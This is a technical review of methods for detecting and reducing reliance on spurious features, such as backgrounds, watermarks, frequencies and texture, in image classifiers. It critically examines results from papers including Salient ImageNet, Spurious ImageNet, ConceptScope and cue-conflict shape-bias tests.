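| Patches in the box | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 / 0.94 | 0.35 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| 1–40 | 0.88 / 1.63 | 0.64 / 1.47 | 0.86 / 1.38 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.37 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.81 |
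| 81–120 | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.53 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 / 0.39 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.57 / 0.40 |

The researchers conclude that networks rely more on the object when they answer correctly. The table supports this for small objects, but for objects that cover more than 80 patches, two of the three networks rely more on the object when they answer incorrectly. The average index supports the conclusion only for DINO. In the network trained on labels, the index was 0.54 for correctly classified images and 0.51 for misclassified ones. In MAE, it was 0.61 and 0.49.

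Object size affects the maximum index partly because it changes how many patches are compared. When an object covers 16 patches, the index divides the largest of 180 influences by the largest of 16. Even if all influences came from the same random distribution, the largest of 180 would usually be higher. For misclassified images, a patch's influence doesn't show what led the network to the wrong class, because it measures the effect on confidence in the correct one.

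On the images that all three networks classified correctly, DINO had the lowest values of both indices for every object size. This is better evidence that training affects how much a network relies on the surroundings, because the comparison uses the same images and boxes. It is consistent with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that models share many biases, since networks can have trouble with the same classes and still rely on the surroundings to different degrees.

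Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the indices against known spurious correlations. They did compare the indices with a second test on 4,375 images, in which they added noise either to the core region or to the rest of the image. The two tests agreed on whether a network relied more on the surroundings in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases, depending on the network and the index. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two independent tests that each flagged 20% of the images would agree on 68% of them by chance.

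They also trained the networks to classify breast masses on mammograms, with the breast replacing the bounding box. In some high-scoring images, the influential patches showed chest fat outside the breast. Such images may merit a radiologist's review, but the researchers didn't report how many there were or test whether the fat changed any diagnosis. The method would also miss a misleading mark inside the breast, because everything there counts as relevant.

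### What a bounding box misses

A box can exclude useful evidence. For all three networks, the classes with the highest maximum index among correctly classified images were space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls. A space bar is hard to recognise without the keyboard around it, and some of the balls take up only one patch. Kang and colleagues found other high scores where the box covered only a few plants in a field of rapeseed, or where an athlete stood next to the ball. A high score can therefore mean that a network used sensible context, or that someone drew the box badly.

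Tracing the object's outline solves only part of this problem. When the researchers replaced the boxes with outlines, most scores changed by less than 0.05. The maximum index tended to rise because influential patches at the edge of the object now counted as outside it.

Neither a box nor an outline can separate one feature of an object from another. If a network identifies cats by the texture of their fur, all the influential patches lie on the cat and both indices are low. The same is true if it relies on a watermark that covers the object. Traces of the camera cause a different problem. They run through the entire image, so removing a patch removes part of the trace along with part of the bird or the background.

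Separating such features requires changing a property of a region without removing the region. In an additional experiment, Moayeri and colleagues turned regions grey to remove their colour, blurred them to remove their texture, or cut them into patches and rotated the patches to disrupt their shape. Removing the colour of a European green lizard's body made a network misclassify it, which shows reliance on a property that no bounding box could isolate. In another picture, blurring the keyboard and desk improved recognition of a desktop computer. Across all 5,000 pairs of class and unit, the effects of these changes on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer correlated at 0.72.

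### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Attribution maps are a more common way to examine a single image. Many methods produce these maps by tracing the network's answer back through its layers or by calculating how the answer would respond to tiny changes in each pixel. When a map highlights a watermark, people tend to conclude that the network learned to use it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested this conclusion with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs.

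They made three versions of the collection. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, half of each in the second, and none in the third. For each version, they trained 25 small image networks with different starting weights and random splits of the data. The table shows how often a network gave a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat, where 50% is chance. The last column shows the average importance of the watermark's pixels divided by the average for the whole image, calculated with one attribution method, Integrated Gradients, on watermarked test pictures of cats.

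| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked | Importance of the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% | 1.89 |
| Half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% | 1.72 |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% | 2.44 |

Only the first group of networks depended on the watermark for accuracy, and they did much worse when it was unrelated to the animal. Yet the maps highlighted the watermark in all three groups, most strongly in the networks trained without watermarks. The results were similar for the four other attribution methods and when the watermark's position varied.

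Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance of the watermark area, depending on the method. The difference in training between the first two groups of networks explained only 2% to 3%. The maps assigned slightly more importance to the watermark when it was a shortcut, but the difference was too small to identify a shortcut from one map.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a structure is. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, highlighted the watermark in much the same way. They also reversed the colour coding, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. But in all three groups, two of the methods now assigned less importance to the watermark's area when the watermark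 was present than when it was absent. This is probably because these methods weight a pixel's effect by its numerical value, so they give little importance to pixels coded close to zero.

A second experiment with animals and vehicles gave a similar result for brightness. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to lightness in bright images than in dark ones, whether or not brightness had indicated the class during training.

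A map may correctly highlight a watermark even when the network was trained without watermarks. Such a network can't have learned the mark as a shortcut, but the mark may still affect its output. These networks' performance fell from 89.8% to 87.1% when half of the test images had a watermark, and to 84.7% when most of the marks were on dogs, apparently because the unfamiliar mark made the networks more likely to answer "cat". The networks trained with watermarks on half of each class provide stronger evidence against the maps, because watermarks barely affected their performance, but even they may have used the marked pixels as a suppressor. The reversed colour coding is the strongest evidence against the maps, since it changed the maps' results with little effect on the networks' performance.

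Averaging attributions over many images can still provide some information about shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* ranked the watermark on zebra pictures against eleven other image segments by importance. As the share of zebra training pictures with a watermark rose from 25% to 100%, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. Over the same range, the watermark's effect on accuracy grew from 3.6% to 50%, and at 100% the network classified every unmarked zebra as a horse. The maps detected the watermark even at 25%, but they were a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

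### Whether patch removal avoids the problem

One advantage of patch removal over the maps that Clark and colleagues tested is that it assigns zero influence to a watermark the network ignores completely, however conspicuous, because removing the watermark doesn't change the output. Kang and colleagues found that their indices correlated only weakly with versions based on Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method. For correctly classified images, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.33. Whether an image appears to show a bias can therefore depend on the method used.

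*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how networks misclassify images when a region is removed by replacing it with a fixed colour, even if the relevant features are still visible. Kang and colleagues show a ResNet-50 classifying a partly masked picture of a panda as a soccer ball. Vision transformers don't need a replacement colour because the masked patches can be left out, and they still classified the eight examples shown correctly. But eight examples are too few to rule out that a network trained on complete images reacts to missing patches in other ways.

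Even a perfect removal method would measure how much a feature influences a network, but not why. Removing a suppressor, such as the sky in the lighting example, also lowers a network's confidence, although a suppressor isn't a shortcut. Clark and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of judging attribution methods by how much performance drops when their top-ranked features are removed, because it favours methods that highlight suppressors. Kang and colleagues use such a test to support their own method. Masking its top patch lowered the label-trained network's confidence by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.02 for Grad-CAM's. But their method selects the patch whose removal lowers confidence most, so it was almost certain to do better on this test.

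Nobody has reported patch removal on Clark and colleagues' three groups of networks, which would be the most direct comparison. The closest evidence is from *Hide and Seek* (2026), which measures importance by hiding recognisable parts of an image. The researchers trained classifiers on images, varying the share that contained a planted shortcut. As the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, both their accuracy on clean images and the importance of the real content fell. The two correlated at 0.85 for celebrity portraits and 0.82 for everyday scenes. This shows that hiding parts of images can track reliance across a series of classifiers, but the figures are averages and don't measure how reliable the method is for a single image.

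The most informative way to test whether a network relies on a suspected cue in a single image is to edit only that cue and compare the network's outputs before and after. If the score for "dog" drops sharply when someone erases a watermark and restores the fur behind it, the network relied on the watermark in that image. Showing that it learned a shortcut also requires knowing how watermarks related to the labels in training, or having a second network for comparison. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) takes the second approach. It ranks the regions of each image by importance, averages the ranks over a dataset, and compares the averages for the model under test with those for a model trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute.

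Comparison with ordinary cases can also help to identify bias in individual images. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that receive both an image and a text, and flags cases in which the balance of importance between the two is unusual. A marker planted in pictures of digits raised the average share of importance assigned to the image from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. But each group contained at most 15 cases, and the method requires reference cases without the shortcut, which are hard to choose when the shortcut is still unknown.

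## Bias in single classes

A network can rely on the background for one class and ignore it for another. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, describe a unit in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that seems to respond to mountains. Mountains are a core feature for the ImageNet classes of mountains, valleys and volcanoes, but a spurious one for the Alpine ibex, the marmot and the ski.

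The structure of the network encourages this kind of sharing. ResNet-50 computes the scores of all 1,000 classes from the same 2,048 units, so a unit that helps to recognise volcanoes can also contribute to the ibex score. If the unit responds to mountains and most ibex photographs show them, giving it a positive weight for the ibex class can lower the training loss.

An average over classes can hide effects on single classes. If a mountain background raises a classifier's accuracy on ibexes by 20 percentage points and lowers it on camels by 20 points, the average effect is zero. Even a nonzero average is hard to interpret, because a classifier should use mountains to recognise a volcano but shouldn't need them to recognise an ibex.

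### Labelling the features of each class

Large-scale labelling of features class by class began with Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*. Moayeri and colleagues' rankings of images use their procedure, in which crowd workers judge the five units that contribute most, on average, to each class's score. Singla and Feizi count a feature as core only if it is always part of the object. (A stag's antlers, which some deer have and others don't, are then neither core nor spurious.)

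Singla and Feizi started with 232 classes, including those on which several networks had been most and least accurate. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit (14%) to be spurious, and these pairs covered 93 classes. The choice of classes doesn't seem to have distorted this share much, because workers later judged 468 of the 3,840 pairs for the other 768 classes (12%) to be spurious. All five units were spurious for the space bar, the miniskirt and the seat belt. Spurious features were more common among units ranked fourth or fifth than among those ranked higher, so searching beyond five units would probably find more.

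Singla and Feizi then tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 uses these features. For each pair, they took the class's 65 training images with the highest activation and added random noise to the region where the unit responded. Noise on the fingers lowered accuracy on band-aids by 41.5 percentage points, and noise on the surrounding keys lowered accuracy on space bars by 46.2 points. For drakes, accuracy on clean images was 95.4%. Noise in any spurious region, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 points, while noise in any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

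In all four networks tested, noise in core regions and noise in spurious regions lowered accuracy by similar amounts on average across classes. This average does not show how differently the ResNet-50 responds to noise in the two kinds of region in pictures of drakes.

The drake result may exaggerate how much the network depends on water. Noise on the head leaves the rest of the duck visible, so a small drop in accuracy may only mean that the network can use other parts. The regions are also imprecise. Singla and colleagues later showed a "spurious" region that covered much of the object, so noise there would damage core features too. Singla and Feizi also report that in 34 of the 93 classes, some spurious region mattered at least 20 points more than some core region. This test is lenient because it compares the most important spurious region with the least important core region.

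### Training with noise around the object

Singla and colleagues extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and produced masks marking a feature's region for more than a million images. Workers confirmed that a unit responded to the same thing across many images for 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. Partly for this reason, the researchers used only the core masks in their tests, enlarging them slightly and treating everything outside them as non-core.

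Core accuracy C is a network's accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy S is its accuracy with noise inside it. A network that tolerates noise well will score high on both, so the researchers divide the difference by the largest difference possible at the same average:

relative core sensitivity = (C − S) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a)), where a = (C + S) / 2

If C is 52% and S is 12%, their average is 32%. The largest possible difference for that average is 64 points, so the relative core sensitivity is 40/64, or 0.625. Across 42 pretrained networks, convolutional ones such as ResNet averaged 0.41 and transformers averaged 0.23. But the masks come from the units of a ResNet-50, so using them may favour networks that respond to the same regions.

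They also propose a training method, core risk minimisation, which minimises the average loss on images with noise outside the core region:

average of loss(f(x + z · (1 − c)), y)

Here f is the network, z is random noise and c is the mask, which is 1 in the core region and 0 elsewhere. If the core region is unknown, c is 1 everywhere and the method reduces to ordinary training. Singla and colleagues wanted this exception because spurious features can be useful. A bright flame can hide the match but is still good evidence that the picture shows a matchstick. In other classes a spurious feature does harm, as the car body did for car wheels in Moayeri and colleagues' rankings.

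The researchers added the noise to only some of the training batches, because networks otherwise adapted to it and did worse on clean images. They combined this with a penalty on how strongly the loss responds to small changes outside the core region. In four runs with a ResNet-50, average core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, spurious accuracy fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, and accuracy on clean images rose by about half a point.

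The test used the same kind of noise as the training, so some of the gain in core accuracy must come from exposure to that noise. The fall in spurious accuracy is better evidence that the networks came to depend more on the object. Both figures are averages over classes, so they don't show whether the networks became worse at recognising matchsticks.

### When the feature alone triggers the class

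A network may use mountains as evidence for an ibex but still not predict "ibex" unless the animal is in the image. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature "harmful" only if it is enough to make a network predict the class when the object is missing. The paper describes two types. Let C_k be the set of images with an object of class k, and S the set of images with the feature.

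In a spurious class extension, the network predicts class k for images that contain the spurious feature but no object of class k. For example, networks classify a bird feeder without any birds as a hummingbird. A spurious shared feature also occurs with another class l, but less often than with k, and the network predicts k for images of l that contain the feature. Jets of water are more common in the training images of fireboats than in those of fountains, and networks misclassify many fountains with jets as fireboats. One feature can cause both problems. For example, networks also classified bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

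Engineers are more likely to notice a shared feature than a class extension, because accuracy on fountains falls when networks label them as fireboats. A class extension may not affect test accuracy at all, because the mislabeled object may not belong to any class in the test set. "Bird feeder," for example, is not one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds, and another 15% show part of one. Singla and Feizi's ranking can miss a feature that appears in only a minority of pictures, because it ranks units by their average contribution to the class. Neuhaus and colleagues find that none of the top five units for hummingbirds in this ranking represents the feeder. They therefore examine how the contributions vary between pictures of the same class.

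For each training image of the class, they multiply every unit's activation by its weight for the class. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these contributions vary most, and each direction can combine many units. If ψ is an image's list of contributions, m is the class average and v is a direction of length 1, the direction adds

α = (sum of the entries of v) · (v · (ψ − m))

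to the class's score. Suppose there are only two units, and their contributions for one image exceed the class average by 1 and 2. The direction (0.6, 0.8) then adds 1.4 × 2.2, or 3.08. The direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), adds 0.2 × (−0.4), or −0.08. Together they make 3, which is exactly how far the image's score lies above the class average.

For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, the researchers generated a picture by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase α. They kept the ten directions whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. One researcher marked a direction as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five training images with the highest α showed the same thing, and heatmaps highlighted it. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person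 removed the cases the two disagreed on, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

This method misses any feature that is equally strong in every picture of a class. Such a feature doesn't vary within the class, so it becomes part of the average m, and no direction isolates it.

### Pictures of the feature without the object

To test the features on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million web images for those with the highest α. They selected pictures that showed the feature but not the object, and two people checked each one. The dataset, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 pictures for each of 100 features. A network's score is the probability that it rates a random genuine picture of the class higher than a random picture of the feature alone, averaged over the 100 classes. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

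They also propose a remedy called SpuFix, which subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class's score:

new score = old score − Σ max(α, 0), over the spurious directions of the class

If the first direction in the two-unit example represented a bird feeder, the score for "hummingbird" would fall by 3.08. SpuFix needs no retraining or new labels. To apply it to another network, the researchers find the direction in that network's contributions that varies most closely with α across the training images of the class.

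| Network | Training data | Score | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |

ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders. This probably helps explain why ConvNeXt-L did much better after training on it first. SpuFix lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 57.4% to 56.8% for the adversarially trained network and by at most 0.1 percentage points for the others. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that some of the lost correct answers had relied on spurious features, since the puck, for example, is often cropped out of the picture.

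A high score doesn't rule out mistakes. If a network gave every bird feeder a 90% probability of being a hummingbird and every real hummingbird 99%, it would score 1 and still classify each feeder as a hummingbird. The dataset also can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are, because the researchers kept only pictures that at least two of four networks had assigned to the class in question. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was one of the four, and its α values guided the search, so its low score is partly a result of the selection.

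The same α values determine what SpuFix subtracts, so this test favours it. Even so, the improvement was small for the networks that already scored above 0.9. SpuFix also can't correct a feature that nobody has labelled.

### Features that separate only some of the classes

*Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* gives a formal condition for class-feature bias, the reliance on features that correlate with only some of the classes. An observation x can cause this bias if, for some group of classes m and some other group n,

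P(group m | x) = P(group m) and P(group n | x) ≠ P(group n)

Suppose a third of all photographs show ducks, a third gulls and a third owls. Of those taken at night, a third show ducks, 60% owls and 7% gulls. Darkness then gives no information about whether the bird is a duck, but it is a strong sign of an owl rather than a gull.

The paper applies this definition to diagnoses with only two possible answers, where the condition can never hold. The probabilities of disease and no disease add up to 1, so an observation that changes one also changes the other.

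The paper's examples suggest a different meaning, in which a feature is more useful for classifying cases of one class than of the other. Suppose that half of all patients are sick, and that a measurement is high in every healthy patient and in half of the sick ones. Any patient with a low value must then be sick, while a patient with a high value has a one in three chance of being sick. A model that used only this measurement would have an average loss of 0.41 on healthy patients (−ln ⅔) and 0.55 on sick ones (half of −ln ⅓).

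The proposed training method therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the two classes' average losses:

λ · |L_sick − L_healthy|

Here λ sets the penalty's strength. The rest of the training loss gives extra weight to whichever class currently has the higher loss. The penalty can shrink if the higher loss falls or the lower one rises. The paper defends the second effect as a way to make the model stop using features that help with only one class.

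But unequal losses are an unreliable sign of such features, because they also arise when one class is rarer, as the paper acknowledges, or harder to recognise. When one class is harder, the penalty could make the model worse at the easier class without removing any bias.

The researchers tested the method on three speech datasets and two image datasets. The table gives the F1 score averaged over both classes and five runs. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its cases that the model identifies with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

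| Task | Ordinary training | Extra weight for the rarer class | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, from interviews | No useful result | 0.483 | 0.627 |
| Depression, from other recordings | 0.714 | 0.746 | 0.782 |
| Dementia, from picture descriptions | 0.493 | 0.489 | 0.530 |
| Breast cancer, from ultrasound images | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.833 |
| Diabetic eye disease, from retina images | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.682 |

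For the images, the gains over the better alternative were 0.019 and 0.015, smaller than the proposed method's standard deviations between runs (0.029 and 0.038). A second experiment with retina images suggests that much of the benefit comes from handling class imbalance. The score rose from 0.568 to 0.604 when a quarter of the training images were positive, but only from 0.621 to 0.633 when half were.

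Clearer evidence comes from artificial data with one feature that was equally useful for both classes and one that was not. The method reduced a linear classifier's normalised weight on the second feature from 0.51 to 0.28. When that feature no longer indicated the class, accuracy on negative cases was 80.2% with the method and 67.9% with ordinary training. The experiments with medical data measured only performance, so they don't show that any of the models relied on a feature of this kind.

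### A few frequencies that are enough for one class

Some features that a network uses for a single class, such as frequencies, are spread across the whole image. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies represent broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies represent fine detail such as narrow stripes. Removing one frequency changes the whole image slightly.

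Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They trained networks on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from its images and recorded how much the loss rose. They kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most, removed all the others from every test image, and retested the network. They call these frequencies a frequency shortcut if the network still recognises many images of the class and also assigns many images of other classes to that class.

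The table gives results for ResNet-18 with four kinds of training. In each cell, the first number is the share of the class's filtered images that the network recognised, and the second is the share of other classes' filtered images that it assigned to the class. AutoAugment and AugMix automatically edit the training images to add variety, and stylised training replaces their textures.

| Training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
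|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% |
| AutoAugment | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% |
| AugMix | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% |
| Stylised | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% |

AugMix weakened the shortcut for zebras but strengthened the one for container ships. Stylised training removed both but produced one for Siamese cats. Average accuracy on complete images stayed between 86% and 92%, so it did not reveal that the shortcuts had moved from one class to another.

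The share of other classes' images is harder to interpret. An image that has lost 95% of its frequencies looks very unlike a photograph, and a network may assign most such images to one default class. After stylised training, that class might be Siamese cat, whichever frequencies remain. A comparison with randomly chosen sets of frequencies would help show whether the particular frequencies matter.

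The method also doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones. It treats stripes as a shortcut for recognizing zebras, although they are part of the animal. Wang and colleagues tested the networks on artworks, toys and other depictions of ten related classes, and counted a horse as correct if the network answered "zebra". The ordinary ResNet-18 gave that answer for only 3% of the horses, while its average accuracy across the ten classes was 37%. Not classifying a horse as a zebra is hardly a mistake, though they treat it as harm from the shortcut. Their picture of a person in zebra-striped clothes is a better example of such harm, because the network confidently classified it as a zebra.

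Removing one frequency at a time can miss frequencies that carry the same information, because the others remain when one is removed. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, search for sets of frequencies instead. They try random combinations of large blocks of frequencies, keep those with the lowest loss for the class, and repeat the search with smaller blocks inside them. On the same ten classes, they found sets that preserved at least 60% recognition for six classes, while the older method had found them for two. Searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes took 220 hours, and they estimate that the older method would have needed 8,500.

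Classes with such a shortcut had above-average accuracy on new photographs and on images with added noise or blur, where textures largely survive. They did worse than the other classes on cartoons, paintings and similar renditions. These results compare different classes, which may also differ in how hard they are to recognise or draw.

The newer method counts only how many filtered images of a class the network still recognises, so if the network assigns that class to damaged images by default, this could be counted as a shortcut. Even if a few frequencies are enough to recognise a class, the network need not depend on them in complete images. The clearest sign of dependence is for window screens, which ResNet-18 recognised in 94% of filtered images but only 66% of complete ones. One of the tested transformers did better on complete images of its shortcut classes than on filtered ones, so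 it must have used other information as well.

### Who separates context from bias

Singla and Feizi had crowd workers judge each feature, and Neuhaus and colleagues used two human labellers. *ConceptScope* automates this judgement. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the 1,024 numbers CLIP computes for each image patch into 32,768 numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original numbers from these. Ideally, each new number stands for one recognisable concept, such as a beach. The researchers kept 3,103 of the new numbers, discarding those that were never strongly active or were active in too many images.

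For each class, the method sorts the concepts into targets, which are essential for recognising the class, and context, which covers everything else. It computes CLIP's similarity between the class name and three versions of an image: the complete image, the image without the concept's region, and the region alone. The alignment score is

½ · (complete / without + alone / complete)

with each ratio averaged over images of the class. In one example, the similarity between a picture and "freight car" fell from 0.25 to 0.20 without the region for the concept "freight train", and rose to 0.27 with that region alone. This gives ½ · (1.25 + 1.08), or about 1.17. Removing the graffiti made hardly any difference. Concepts whose alignment is high relative to the others in the class become targets.

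CLIP might associate an object with its usual background. To test this, the researchers pasted albatrosses onto ocean and forest scenes. CLIP rated the ocean pictures as more similar to "albatross", but the ocean's alignment score stayed between 0.83 and 0.88, compared with 1.05 to 1.15 for the concept "seabird". Three versions of CLIP, trained on different data, sorted concepts in almost the same way. But all three were trained on captioned images, so they may share some associations.

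A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. For example, beaches are a bias for the leatherback turtle because about 75% of its ImageNet photographs show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater.

*ConceptScope* defines a bias as a concept that occurs disproportionately often with a class, but this definition doesn't compare the class with other classes. Land could therefore count as a bias for both waterbirds and landbirds even if it were equally common with each. The signature that appears on only a tenth of the waterbird photographs would probably fall below the threshold. Discarding concepts that are active in too many images removes some widespread backgrounds, but it doesn't help detect the signature.

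The threshold depends on the class's own concepts, so it will usually mark at least one as a bias. In a normal distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. A class with 16 context concepts would therefore have about 2.5 biases, however varied its pictures were. The reported average of 2.45 per class is weak evidence about how biased the datasets are. The researchers chose one standard deviation because it separated the concepts into the clearest clusters, but this doesn't show whether a concept misleads a network.

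In tests on benchmarks with known biases, the method retrieved ten pictures for each bias. All of them were correct for Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits, and 73% to 74% were correct for NICO++. But every class in these benchmarks has a bias, so the tests can't measure how often the method flags harmless context.

The distinction between targets and biases has better support. The researchers divided test images by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than the class average. Across 34 networks, accuracy was generally higher when the target was strong and the bias was weak than in the reverse case.

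Graffiti on freight cars shows how the automatic and human methods can complement each other. *ConceptScope* identifies graffiti as common in the class but not essential to it. Neuhaus and colleagues found pictures of graffiti without any train that four networks classified as freight cars. Railway tracks also often appear with freight cars. Whether a classifier may use them as evidence depends on its purpose, which the class name given to CLIP doesn't specify.

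## Cue preferences across a whole dataset

Graffiti misleads networks about a single class, freight cars. Some researchers claim more broadly that networks rely on one kind of cue more than another in every class, and in particular on texture more than shape. Shape is an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts. Texture is a repeated surface pattern, such as fur or brickwork. Both normally belong to the object, so texture is superficial only if people want the network to classify objects by shape.

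### When shape and texture disagree

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape and the texture both indicate a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. Researchers therefore create cue-conflict images, in which the two cues point to different classes. For example, an image might combine the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. If a network names the class of the shape for n_s images and the class of the texture for n_t images, then

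shape preference = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Many papers call this number the "shape bias". It ignores all other answers, as three invented networks tested on 1,000 images show.

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 640 | 160 | 200 | 0.8 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 920 | 0.8 |
| C | 300 | 300 | 400 | 0.5 |

A and B have the same score, although B recognises only a tenth as many shapes as A. B also scores higher than C, which recognises almost five times as many shapes as B. If training raises a network's score, the network may only have become worse at recognising textures.

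Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced this test in 2019. They used style transfer, in which a neural network repaints one picture in the style of another, to combine the shapes and textures of 16 classes. People mostly classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, mostly classified them by texture. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that adults score about 0.96 and neural networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4.

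Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, investigated the cause of texture bias. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape's class for 11.7% of the images and the texture's class for 48.4%, a shape preference of 0.195. But convolutional networks could learn to classify by shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so that the two cues differed only in scale, and both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Replacing convolution with attention, the main operation in transformers, hardly changed the shape preference on the original test (0.20, compared with 0.23 for a matching convolutional network).

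How training images were cropped mattered more. Standard training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of a picture, which may cut off most of a cat's outline but leave plenty of fur. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, the shape preference rose from 0.195 to 0.284 for ResNet-50 and from 0.282 to 0.375 for AlexNet. The networks also represented more shape information than they used. A linear classifier could read the shape's class from the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-50 trained on central crops with 66.2% accuracy, but the network gave that class for only 16.3% of the images.

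### Weakening one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues reject the claim that these networks inherently prefer texture. They object to tests that force a choice between two cues, because a network might follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict image and still depend more on the other one in ordinary photographs. Such tests also leave out colour.

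They also find faults in the original images and procedure. The borrowed textures contain colours and pieces of outline, so a boat painted in the style of a chair also shows parts of a chair. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which makes it more available to a network. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

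Their alternative is cue suppression, which weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy remains:

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue weakened / accuracy on the original images

Cutting an image into a grid of squares and shuffling them disrupts shape. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, or global shape, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts, or local shape. Smoothing away fine detail with a filter that preserves most edges weakens texture, and turning the image grey removes colour.

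Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images in 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written names. The table shows the relative accuracy of the people and some of the networks.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
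| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training, which includes longer schedules and more varied edits of the training images, considerably reduced this dependence in ResNet-50. But EfficientNet remained highly dependent on local shape despite modern training, so training doesn't fully explain the dependence. CLIP came closest to the human results.

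The comparison between people and networks is more reliable than the comparison between cues, because the manipulations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in an image, while shuffling a six-by-six grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy much more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.07 on shuffled images and 0.54 when the researchers drew only the edges onto unshuffled images. The edges account for a considerable part of the loss, though they also slightly interrupt the object's own contours.

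Much of the disagreement with the original finding depends on what counts as shape. The basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy from smoothing than from shuffling the three-by-three grid, so it showed no sign of relying more on overall outline than on texture. This fits the older view that such networks recognise objects mostly from small pieces of an image. The new result is that these pieces need intact edges and parts, and that surface pattern alone is often not enough.

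### Medical and satellite images

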